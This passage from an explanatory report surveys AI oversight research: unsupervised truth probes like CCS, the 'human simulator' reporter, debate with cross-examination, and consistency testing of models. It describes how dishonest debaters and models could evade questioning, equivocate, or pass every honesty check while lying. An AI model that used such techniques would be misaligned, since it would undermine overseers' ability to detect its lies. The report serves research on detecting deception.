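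They then tested how much ordinary wording choices matter, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They added a standard instruction to take each question literally and avoid myths, with and without a fictional Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, both versions improved accuracy over the plain prompt, especially for PCA and k-means. The researchers argue that such details shouldn't matter to a method that detects knowledge. This evidence is less convincing than the other results, because an instruction to avoid myths may also change what the model works out as it reads. But a tester without labels still couldn't tell which prompt to trust.

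The last experiment compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question and found that they agreed more often than those of two independent methods with the same accuracy would. Both methods seem to find whichever feature is most prominent in the contrast pairs, and on simple benchmarks that feature often matches the correct answer.

### Does the "banana" probe have a low loss?

When the researchers presented this work on an online forum, a reader objected that the random-word result seemed to contradict the theory. Both halves of a contrast pair end in the same word, so a probe that only detects "Banana" would give them the same reading. This violates negation consistency as badly as possible, and CCS should therefore have rejected the probe.

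The authors replied that CCS had learned a different probe, which combines the random word with the label before it. The table compares the two probes.

| End of the text | Simple "banana" probe | Combined probe |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 |

The combined probe outputs 1 when the text ends in "Banana" or the label is "negative", but not both (an exclusive or). Its outputs for each pair add up to 1, so its loss is zero, and its final answer depends only on the random word. It is the probe from the first theorem, with the "Banana" ending in place of an even number of letters.

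The normalisation step in CCS does not remove this combination. Subtracting the averages removes the difference between "positive" and "negative" labels, but each label appears with "Banana" half the time and with "Shed" the other half, so the combined feature averages out within each label and the subtraction leaves it in place. Truth survives for the same reason, because a completed text is true when its label matches the review's sentiment.

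The reader then asked why a language model would represent such an odd combination in a form that a linear probe could read, adding that it would be shocking if models did this for features in general. The authors replied that they had seen it in plots left out of the paper, but they would not claim that it always happens. They speculated that it helps with later computation, particularly when a statement is followed by "Yes" or "No". The objection doesn't affect the theorem, but the account of what CCS learned in this experiment rests partly on unpublished plots.

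### The human simulator

A random word is easy to notice and remove. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an alternative to the model's belief that is much harder to detect and rule out. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor works out what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some way, even though the video won't show it.

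The designers want the AI to tell them about the tampering. They add a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal computations, and train it on situations simple enough for people to know the right answers. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

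The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, and different answers when the tampering is good enough to fool them. If the people labelling the training data make mistakes, the human simulator even fits the labels better, because it reproduces those mistakes.

Negation consistency doesn't separate the human simulator from the direct translator either. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The human simulator answers that the diamond is in the vault and that it isn't missing. The direct translator gives the opposite answers, and both sets of answers are consistent. Further rules about paraphrases or combined statements may not help much, because a sensible person's mistaken beliefs usually obey those too. A model that represented the theft but gave the human simulator's answers could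 pass every check, even though it would be dishonest in the sense used here.

Researchers call the problem of training an AI to report its beliefs honestly "eliciting latent knowledge". Friedl (2026) defines it precisely using causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions and the facts around it affect one another. In the original report, Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that works even in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample was enough for a method to fail.

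### Can a few more bits pick out belief?

Burns was aware of the human simulator, but he did not demand a solution for the worst case. He expected useful regularities in how neural networks represent things to make the problem manageable, and proposed to solve it in four steps:

1. A model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. Working out what Bill Gates would think about a random question rarely helps to predict the next word, unless the prompt mentions him.
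2. A tester can list these features. After CCS finds one, a modified version looks for another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
3. One feature on the list is the model's own belief.
4. A few more bits of information identify it, such as its confidence on questions that no human can answer.

Burns also considered a harder case in which the list includes "what a misaligned AI would say". On very hard questions, that feature could be as confident as the model's belief. His idea was that a simulated liar has to keep track of when it is lying. The two features disagree exactly where the simulated AI lies, so the disagreements should be easier to predict from the representations behind the lies than from those behind the honest answers. He offered this only as a sketch, and it assumes the simulated AI does not know about the test.

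The first step is the most doubtful. The theorems don't refute it, because they cover every possible way of sorting the questions, whereas Burns was counting only the features that a model actually represents. But Farquhar and colleagues expect the number of represented features to be large as well. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and a network can store many features.

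In the forum discussion, they also doubted that the fourth step would work, because a capable model could simulate agents that know as much as it does. It might even represent an agent identical to itself except on one point, to consider whether it is wrong about that point. Confidence on hard questions would not distinguish that agent's beliefs from the model's own. The researchers admitted that they had no solid evidence against Burns's claim that there are few such features, but they still put the chance that CCS would not be directly helpful for aligning AI above 95%. For unsupervised consistency methods in general, they put that chance at about 70%.

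Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2021 report, had replied to Burns that how simply a model represents the truth matters more than whether the method is supervised or unsupervised. If a linear probe can read the truth from the activations, answering honestly is much simpler than calculating answers that merely look true. Stricter consistency checks could easily rule out truth-like features that fall short of such a calculation. On this view, those features are not a big problem as long as the truth has a very simple representation.

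Christiano was less sure that a model would represent the truth of sentences in human language in a simple form once it understands things that people don't. He still gave better than even odds that reporting the truth would remain simpler than the alternatives, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns gave a 75 to 80% chance to his hypothesis that such models will represent whether an input is true much as current ones represent truth-like features. Most of that probability came from the possibility that researchers could easily modify a model to make it do this.

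The later experiments support Christiano's emphasis on simplicity, but they also show that simplicity can favour the wrong feature. The random words and Alice's stated opinions were simple enough for a linear probe to find, and the probe often settled on them. Stricter checks would probably eliminate the random words, as Farquhar and his co-authors accept. A probe that sorts statements by whether "Banana" follows them will give inconsistent readings for "A", "B" and "A and B". A coherent person's beliefs are harder to eliminate, and the experiments provide little evidence of how simply models represent those beliefs when the prompt doesn't state them.

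Strict checks could also reject the model's real beliefs. Keeping probabilities coherent across many related claims takes enormous computation, so even a very capable model will probably hold some conflicting beliefs. A simulated character with fewer and simpler opinions could then pass more checks than the model's own beliefs would.

### Stress tests in 2026

CCS and ICM did well on benchmarks that had similar numbers of true and false items, an answer to every question, and few features more salient to the model than truth. These properties made the task easier, and Canavan and colleagues removed them one at a time. They tested CCS, PCA and several ways of prompting Llama 3.1 models, along with easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe on labelled easy examples and applies it to harder ones. Instead of ICM, they used bootstrapped prompting, a substitute that repeatedly relabels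 the data and needs less compute.

The first tests added features more salient than truth. The model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem, and in one version the prompt added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. With that addition, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution shifted most results by less than 5 points, and changing the tense shifted them by less than 2. The loss seems to depend on how salient the distraction is to the model.

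Two other datasets contained naturally occurring distractions. One consisted of statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. The other dataset contained comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

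These results are more worrying than those for "Banana" and "Shed", because someone would have to notice the distraction before removing it. They are indirect evidence about ICM, which might have done better or worse than its substitute. But ICM failed with the poems about the sun, which suggests that it has the same weakness.

The researchers next tested the methods with unbalanced training data, because a company that searches its AI's computer commands for sabotage will find mostly harmless ones. They trained the methods on sets of command sequences of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe. They then measured the chance that a method would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. With 99% or 100% safe examples, no method scored above 0.75 except easy-to-hard generalisation, which doesn't use the unbalanced data and reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter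 Llama. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

Imbalance was less harmful in maths than the theory suggests. If every solution in the training set is wrong, the normalisation step should remove the truth along with the labels. Yet CCS and PCA did about as well or better with only wrong solutions than with a balanced set. With only correct solutions, they did much worse, as expected. The researchers describe the result with only wrong solutions as surprising and do not explain it.

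The final challenge mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. An ideal method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling ones to the politics. The researchers measured how much of the spread in scores came from the maths. A result of 50% would mean that the maths and politics scores had the same range. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, even though some were good at judging the maths.

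CCS failed because it mostly learned to tell maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting failed because it classified all the politically liberal answers as correct, according to a summary by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues. This is a problem for Burns's fourth step, which treats confidence on very hard questions as a sign of the model's own belief. A feature that tracks political leaning can also be confident, even on questions where there is nothing to know. Burns had factual questions in mind, so the experiment doesn't test his proposal directly, but a tester would need some other way to tell whether confidence comes from belief or from political leaning.

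In all these experiments, the researchers could check the answers against known labels. People would use unsupervised methods mainly where such labels don't exist, for example to find out whether an AI is breaking the law in ways that humans wouldn't notice. In those cases, the method's output wouldn't show that it had settled on the wrong feature. None of the tests involved a model trying to hide its beliefs, so they may also underestimate the difficulty.

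### Attempts at repair

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more robust. One was to combine 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions, in the hope that some would track the truth even if the most prominent feature did not. In one version, they reversed any probe that disagreed with the current majority on more than half the examples. Combining them works only if truth is what the probes have in common. If most of them partly track political leaning, the vote will strengthen that signal instead.

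The other approach was to add easy labelled data, such as statements about which of two numbers is larger. One version trained the probe to minimise the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. Another weighted each probe in an ensemble according to how well it did on the easy questions. The labels provide some of the information that the consistency rules lack, if the feature that separates true from false in simple arithmetic also does so in the harder task.

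Both approaches helped sometimes, but not reliably. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided the political distraction in the PolitiFact statements but not the toxicity distraction in the news comments. When the researchers rescaled the probes so that none would dominate the ensemble, performance got worse on the maths problems with the professor's opinion.

They also tested Cluster-Norm, which Laurito and colleagues proposed in 2024 to fix the normalisation step in CCS. It groups similar contrast pairs, then subtracts the averages within each group. If one group contains all the "Banana" pairs and another all the "Shed" pairs, this removes the combined feature that misled CCS, because within each group that feature depends only on the label. But if the groups follow the sentiment of the reviews, the same subtraction removes the truth feature. On the maths problems with the professor's opinion, Cluster-Norm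 did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA.

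## How does a debate opponent hunt for contradictions?

In a debate, nobody has to write the consistency checks in advance. A second model reads each answer and decides what to attack next, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. The basic game goes as follows:

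1. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
4. One debater wins and the other loses.

Both debaters can be copies of one model, which learns by playing against itself. The trained model can later answer questions without holding a debate. The game has to be strictly competitive, because if it rewarded both debaters for appearing honest, they could agree on a story that is consistent but false.

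The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

### Narrowing an argument to one point

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them believes nothing more will change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because the debaters follow a single line of argument. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses because she has given up her claim that Alaska is best.

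The same narrowing works on a counting problem. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below one million, which are too many for the judge to count. Her figures for the lower and upper halves of the range must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of those figures is wrong. Bob names a half with an error, Alice splits it in two and gives a figure for each part, and they repeat this. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

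A fixed test could use the same rule about halves and totals. But if Alice misclassified a single number and the tester checked numbers at random, the tester would need about 500,000 attempts on average to find it. Bob can lead the judge to it in 20 rounds because he can work out the true counts. Irving and colleagues add that debate could work even when no human could think of questions that test consistency well enough, because the opponent supplies those questions.

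The judge may also need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a debate in which one side writes out every step of a computation and the other gives the location of one mistake. For a circuit of $2^{20}$ (about a million) logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits to find the disputed gate and three more for its two inputs and its output. They call this cross-examination, but elsewhere in this report the term means questioning copies of a debater. Their proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show how hard the mistake is to find.

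### Conflicts that a judge can recognise

An opponent can look for claims that conflict with each other or with evidence. Irving and colleagues illustrate both with a game in which the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. Alice truthfully says that it is a cat and that a small rectangle contains its green eye. Bob says it is a dog playing in the grass, and that the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs another lie to explain why there is no green there, and every lie commits him to more claims about the picture. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel. Each debater may reveal one pixel per game, so Alice reveals that one and wins.

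The pixel settles the dispute because neither side can fake it. A debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Similarly, an opponent can't expose a coherent falsehood if none of its parts conflict with anything the judge can check.

The honest player usually won these informal games. Irving and colleagues ran a more careful test on a simpler game without language. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing six of its pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. When the liar had to name a false digit at the start, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images. When the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one, the honest program won on only 74.4%. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. Much of the honest program's advantage therefore came from making the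 liar commit to one answer.

The judge still has to understand the final point. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims a particular lemma contains the first mistake. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference from three premises that both accept. A judge who doesn't know the technical terms may still see that the conclusion follows. Alice can't then reject a premise, because she said everything before the lemma was correct.

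This can fail if the judge's prior beliefs are too strong for any argument to overcome. It can also fail when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, none of them decisive, or on concepts that nobody can break into steps a layperson could check. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges gave probabilities, so they could express low confidence when a debate didn't help them.

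### Evasion and equivocation in the 2019 experiments

*Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested debate in late 2019 with people in all the roles. They settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

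One reason was that dishonest debaters could evade questions. In a debate about ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice's density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question, which delayed an answer and changed the subject. Judges found it hard to track which questions were unanswered.

Dishonest debaters also did well when they controlled how the judge approached the problem. They could break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true claims within that framework, so a search for contradictions among those claims would find none.

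The team then tried a stricter format. Each debater supported an answer with a few short claims, the other raised objections, and the next round dealt with only one of them. This exposed equivocation, in which a debater changes what a claim means depending on which part the opponent challenges.

In one case, a debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". When either part of this claim was challenged, the debater used the meaning of "the iceberg" that made that part true. If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill over. If it includes the air, an increase in its displacement would make the water spill over, but its displacement does not increase.

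In a simpler example, a debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent challenges the lower half, or 5 and 7 if the opponent challenges the upper half. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but together they count 5 twice.

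In this example, the opponent can simply ask whether "between" includes the endpoints. Resolving ambiguity is harder when an argument contains several ambiguous phrases and each debater has only 250 characters per round. The judge can't penalise every ambiguity, because honest debaters are ambiguous too at that length. If the opponent asks for a definition during the debate, the dishonest debater can anticipate the attack before choosing one.

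### Questioning a copy

To deal with equivocation, Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination:

1. A debater picks something that the opponent wrote earlier, such as a claim or an objection.
2. The game makes a copy of the opponent as it was immediately after writing it. The copy knows nothing about the rest of the debate.
3. The debater asks the copy a question, and the copy answers. Each may use up to 200 characters.
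4. The debater can ask again several times, for example ten, using copies that can't communicate with one another.
5. The debater chooses which question and answer to quote to the judge, in place of an argument.

The judge doesn't have to read the rest of the questioning. Under the rules, the judge must also assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater caught lying should lose.

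In the team's example of a debate about primes, the honest debater asked what "between 5 and 10" meant in terms of "<", ">" and "=". Either definition exposes an error:

| Definition | Primes in the upper half | What the opponent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 is included | 5 and 7 | The halves overlap, so their counts don't add up to the total |
| 5 is excluded | 7 | The upper half contains one prime, not two |

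The dishonest debater excluded 5, and the honest debater attacked the claim that the upper half contained two primes. If some copies had included 5 and others had not, the honest debater could have quoted the contradiction.

A dishonest debater faces the same choice in longer arguments. It can settle all the details in advance, which gives the opponent a fixed argument to search for a flaw. Or it can leave details open, in which case copies of it that don't know which answer is convenient are likely to disagree. A debater that settles the details in advance may never contradict itself under cross-examination, so the opponent still has to find the false step in the argument and get the judge to recognise it.

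A copy's third option is to refuse to answer, perhaps by replying that the claim is neither true nor false because the question frames it badly. The opponent can then quote this reply if the debater later relies on the claim. Barnes and colleagues still think that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the rule. They also worry about arguments so long or confusing that neither debater can find the flaw, later called obfuscated arguments. A reader of their account raised the opposite problem, that a dishonest debater could ask something so obscure that even two honest copies would answer differently.

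The evidence for cross-examination from these experiments is informal. Barnes and colleagues say it seems to help in practice but report no success rates. They had to approximate the copying because their debaters were people. If an answer surprised the questioner, the debate could return to the earlier round and continue with that answer fixed, which required both sides to act in good faith. They had not yet tested a second version, in which a teammate who had left the room stood in for the copy.

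Language models are much easier to copy, since one can restart them from an earlier point in the conversation. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which debaters can also inspect the internals of their opponent's earlier copies. Irving and colleagues had suggested giving each debater the other's activations, which they thought would make intentional lies trivial to discover, if not to refute. Both proposals would combine an adaptive opponent with access to activations, but neither paper reports an experiment that does so.

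### What separated copies add in theory

Complexity theory offers a way to compare debate with and without cross-examination. Suppose the judge is a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alice wants $H$ to accept and Bob wants it to reject. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

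In words, she has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next statement, and so on until $H$ accepts. Irving and colleagues show that such debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. Ordinary debate can't go further, because a computer could find the winner by trying every possible debate in turn, with only enough memory for one transcript.

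Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution is exponentially long. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger, though nobody has proved this.

An investigator who questions witnesses in separate rooms gains a similar advantage. A single witness can adjust a story as the questions go on, but two who can't hear each other have to answer from a story they agreed on beforehand. The investigator can then test any detail of that story, even if the whole of it is too long to hear. In a matching result from complexity theory, a limited verifier can check problems in PSPACE by questioning one all-powerful prover, and problems in NEXP by questioning two that can't communicate.

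Suppose Alice lies in a debate about the result of a computation with $2^{100}$ steps. If the judge could read the complete state of the machine at any step, Bob could narrow the dispute to one step in 100 rounds, just as with the primes. But if each state is too large to read, Alice can give only a short description of the state at the midpoint, and that description may fit many states. She can then mean a state that follows from the start when Bob challenges the first half of the computation, and a different one that leads to her false result when he challenges the second half.

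With cross-examination, Bob can ask copies of Alice, taken from the start of the debate, for any single bit of any state. A copy doesn't know which half is in dispute, so its answer can't depend on that. If the copies tend to give the same answer to each possible question, those answers form a complete record of the computation. The record is far too long to write out, but since the final result is false, it must contain a step that doesn't follow from the one before. Bob leads the debate to that step, where only a few bits matter and the judge can read them. If Alice changes one of those bits to save her argument, Bob quotes a copy that gave the original value.

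This argument requires debaters that can find one bad step in an exponentially large record, copies that are completely isolated, and a judge who makes no mistakes. It also assumes that each debater knows how the other's copies would answer, because both debaters are copies of one model. In practice, two copies that have been thinking about different parts of a problem might not know how the other would answer.

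Training may also cause trouble, because a debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but must be able to coordinate with its own copies, and the opponent is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of identical players and suspect that the game has no stable solution. Irving and colleagues had warned that their PSPACE result was only an analogy for what trained models might do.

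### Bounding the chance that a false claim passes

People often have to question a single model without a second model to argue against it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask when such questioning justifies accepting a claim. In their main example, a language model has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that the schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists all $J$ requirements that must hold, for instance that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records.

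If the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement fails. A random check finds it with probability at least $1/J$, whatever the model says, so the chance that a false claim passes one check is at most $q = 1 - 1/J$. People also make mistakes. If the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability at least $c$, and every botched check might pass, the bound becomes

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1 - q)$$

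The organiser keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$, and one failed check ends the review with a rejection. The organiser accepts the claim when the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of approving a false claim.

For a false claim, the score is multiplied by $1/\bar q$ with probability at most $\bar q$ and otherwise drops to zero, so it can't grow on average. With $\delta = 0.05$, the score has to reach 20, and a score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This guarantee holds no matter how the model adapts its answers or when the organiser stops.

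Follow-up questions can break it, because the model's answers influence what the organiser asks next. A deceptive model could mention a suspicious but harmless entry and draw attention away from the real conflict. Zhang and colleagues therefore reserve a fixed probability $\lambda$ in every round for a random check from the complete list. The organiser is free to choose the other questions in light of the conversation. The model sees each question but not whether it was random, so it can't save its careful answers for the random ones. If a random check catches a false claim with probability at least $\rho$, then

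$$q = 1 - \lambda\rho$$

This holds even if the follow-up questions never find anything. They may expose a conflict sooner, but they earn no extra credit towards acceptance.

The number of checks needed can be very high. With 100 requirements, $c = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the organiser needs 332 passed checks if every question is random, and 1,663 if only a fifth are. Over that many rounds, an organiser who makes mistakes would probably reject a good schedule at some point. It would be much easier to check all 100 requirements once. The method works better when each check is more likely to catch an error. For a claimed product of two matrices, a standard randomised test catches any error at least half the time, so five correctly run tests reduce the risk of passing a wrong product to about 3%.

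Zhang and colleagues' guarantee applies to false claims, whether the model is lying or mistaken. It depends on the list of requirements being complete and the records being correct. They haven't tested whether people can carry out the checks reliably.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another freely, without the random checks or the scoring rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to difficult science questions, and its questioner, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 6.1% of them. Haiku accepted 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could be due to chance. The same pair did much worse on the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, even though Sonnet was not told to deceive. Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers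 without any change, compared with 25.0% of its correct ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

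## Does adaptive search find inconsistencies that fixed checks miss?

The closest comparison of the two approaches comes from chess. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human, for contradictions in how it evaluates positions. They first tried random positions, then used a search guided by the program's earlier scores. Chess evaluations don't involve lying, so the experiment shows only how well each approach finds errors.

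### Random boards and evolved boards

Leela gives each position a score between −1, a certain loss for the player whose turn it is, and 1, a certain win. Pawns are the only chess pieces that always move in one direction, so if there are no pawns and no castling, rotating the board 180 degrees doesn't change the game, and the score should stay the same. If Leela gives 0.8 (close to a win) before the rotation and 0 (a draw) after it, the violation is 0.8, and at least one of the scores is badly wrong.

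For the random test, the researchers generated 50,000 such boards. For the adaptive test, they used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

1. It starts with 1,000 random boards and measures the gap between Leela's scores for each board and its half-turn.
2. It favours the boards with the largest gaps when choosing which ones to keep.
3. It swaps pieces between pairs of these boards, then makes a small random change to each, such as moving a piece to a neighbouring square.
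4. It repeats this for up to 20 generations and then starts again with new random boards, until it has examined 50,000 in total.

In both tests, Leela searched 1,600 nodes (possible later positions) before scoring each board. Genetic algorithms involve chance, so the researchers ran theirs three times. The table shows how many boards had a gap above each threshold.

| Gap larger than | Random boards | Genetic search, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
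|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.08% |

The genetic search found severe failures more often than the random test did, but it didn't find more failures overall. Gaps above 0.75 were 8 to 20 times as common, and the second run found a gap above 1, larger than any in the random test. Gaps above 0.1 were no more common, and gaps above 0.05 were more than a third less common.

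The fall in small gaps may come from how the boards were scored. In their main experiments, Fluri and colleagues compared each random board with seven rotations and reflections and recorded the largest difference. The genetic search used only the 180-degree rotation. They don't say which method they used for the random boards in this comparison. If they used all seven, the random boards had more chances to show a gap, and the table understates how much the search helped.

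### How many tests does it take to find one failure?

Suppose a fraction $p$ of all boards has a severe failure, and a tester draws $n$ boards independently. The chance of finding at least one failure is $1 - (1-p)^n$. For this to reach 95%, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

That comes to about 30,000 boards at the random rate of 0.01%, and about 3,300 at the 0.09% rate of the first genetic run.

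Both numbers are rough. A rate of 0.01% means about five boards out of 50,000, but with rounding it could be anywhere from three to seven, so the random tester might need as few as 21,000 boards or as many as 50,000. The figure for the genetic search is even less certain because its boards aren't independent. Many descend from the same board and may share its failure. A full cycle of 20 generations uses 20,000 boards, so unless some cycles stopped early, a run of 50,000 contains only two or three separate populations. Another search might find dozens of related failures or none.

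The comparison is also based on the number of boards rather than computing time. Adaptive search takes some extra work to select and alter boards, and it must score each generation before producing the next, whereas a tester can evaluate all the random boards at once.

Random testing is much cheaper when failures are common. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, in versions from March 2023, a fixed set of 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants. Besides negation and paraphrase consistency, they tested whether forecasts moved in a possible direction over time. The men's 100-metre record, for example, can't get slower between 2028 and 2032. They also tested Bayes' rule, which requires that

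$$\Pr(A \mid B)\Pr(B) = \Pr(B \mid A)\Pr(A)$$

The table shows how often the violation was above 0.2.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 violates negation consistency often enough that 26 random pairs of questions would give a 95% chance of finding a violation, so adaptive search isn't needed to find one.

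GPT-4 scores far worse on Bayes' rule than on the other checks partly because of how the researchers measured violations. They took the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of 0.04 counts as a violation of 0.2. Suppose a model gives both A and B a 50% chance, A a 90% chance if B happens, and B an 80% chance if A happens. The two sides are 0.45 and 0.40, and the square root of the difference is 0.22. GPT-4's 58.8% on this check therefore isn't comparable with its 10.9% on negation. It is still a sign that the check is demanding, since GPT-4 did little better on it than GPT-3.5-turbo.

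Most of these violations weren't due to randomness. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times in identical words, only 6% of the tests produced a gap above 0.2, compared with about 30% for paraphrases. Most of the violations weren't signs of dishonesty either. Many of the model's largest negation violations occurred because it overlooked the word "not", or reasoned correctly and then gave the probability of the opposite event.

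Failures become rarer as systems improve, which strengthens the case for adaptive search. Fluri and colleagues measured this decline with another chess check, which requires Leela's evaluation of a position to stay about the same after Leela plays its own recommended move. When they let Leela search 3,200 nodes instead of 400, failures became 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on the size of the gap between the two evaluations. Gaps above 0.25 fell from 0.2% of positions to 0.03%. To have a 95% chance of finding one, a random tester would need about 10,000 positions instead of 1,500.

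They expect that failures in stronger systems may become so rare that only a guided search can find them. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because they ran the genetic algorithm at only one level of search. Related evidence comes from Go. In *Adversarial policies in Go* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary that won 72% of its games against the program KataGo, even when KataGo searched with 10 million visits. However, the adversary was trained to win, not to expose contradictions.

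A large enough fixed test can also find severe failures. The recommended-move check, run on 400,000 positions from games between strong players, found one in which Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After Leela's recommended move, that estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

### Changing the fact that matters most

In a legal experiment, the researchers chose a target by looking inside a version of BERT that predicts whether a case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Each case is a list of facts. They had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one fact, checked by hand that its meaning hadn't changed, and looked for a change in the model's prediction.

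When they picked the fact to reword at random, the model was very consistent. Its prediction changed only in some cases where it had started close to 50%. They then reworded the fact given the most weight by the model's attention layer, the part of the network that sets how much each fact counts. This changed the prediction in 50% of the cases where the model had originally predicted no violation, but in only 7% of the cases where it had predicted one.

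A tester who used only random facts would have thought the model reliable. But the researchers' advantage came from access to the model's internals, since they chose each fact before seeing how the model reacted to any rewording. An opponent that saw only the model's predictions would have had to find the important fact by trial and error.

The result also depends on accurate paraphrases. In an example from the paper, "several plots of land" becomes "numerous land plots" in one version and "a few different plots" in another. Such differences probably don't matter for most facts, but they could matter for a fact that decides the case. Bad paraphrases are therefore more likely to affect the targeted test than the random one.

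Targeting helps less when the inputs are simple. In a fixed test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, based on a few details such as the charge and the number of earlier convictions. The researchers made ten variants of each suspect with a better or worse record. In 78 cases (5%), the model became more lenient when the record was worse or stricter when it was better, and it switched all the way between yes and no in only ten of those. The researchers attribute the low rate to the small number of details, which makes it easy to apply a simple and mostly consistent rule.

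### One language model questioning another

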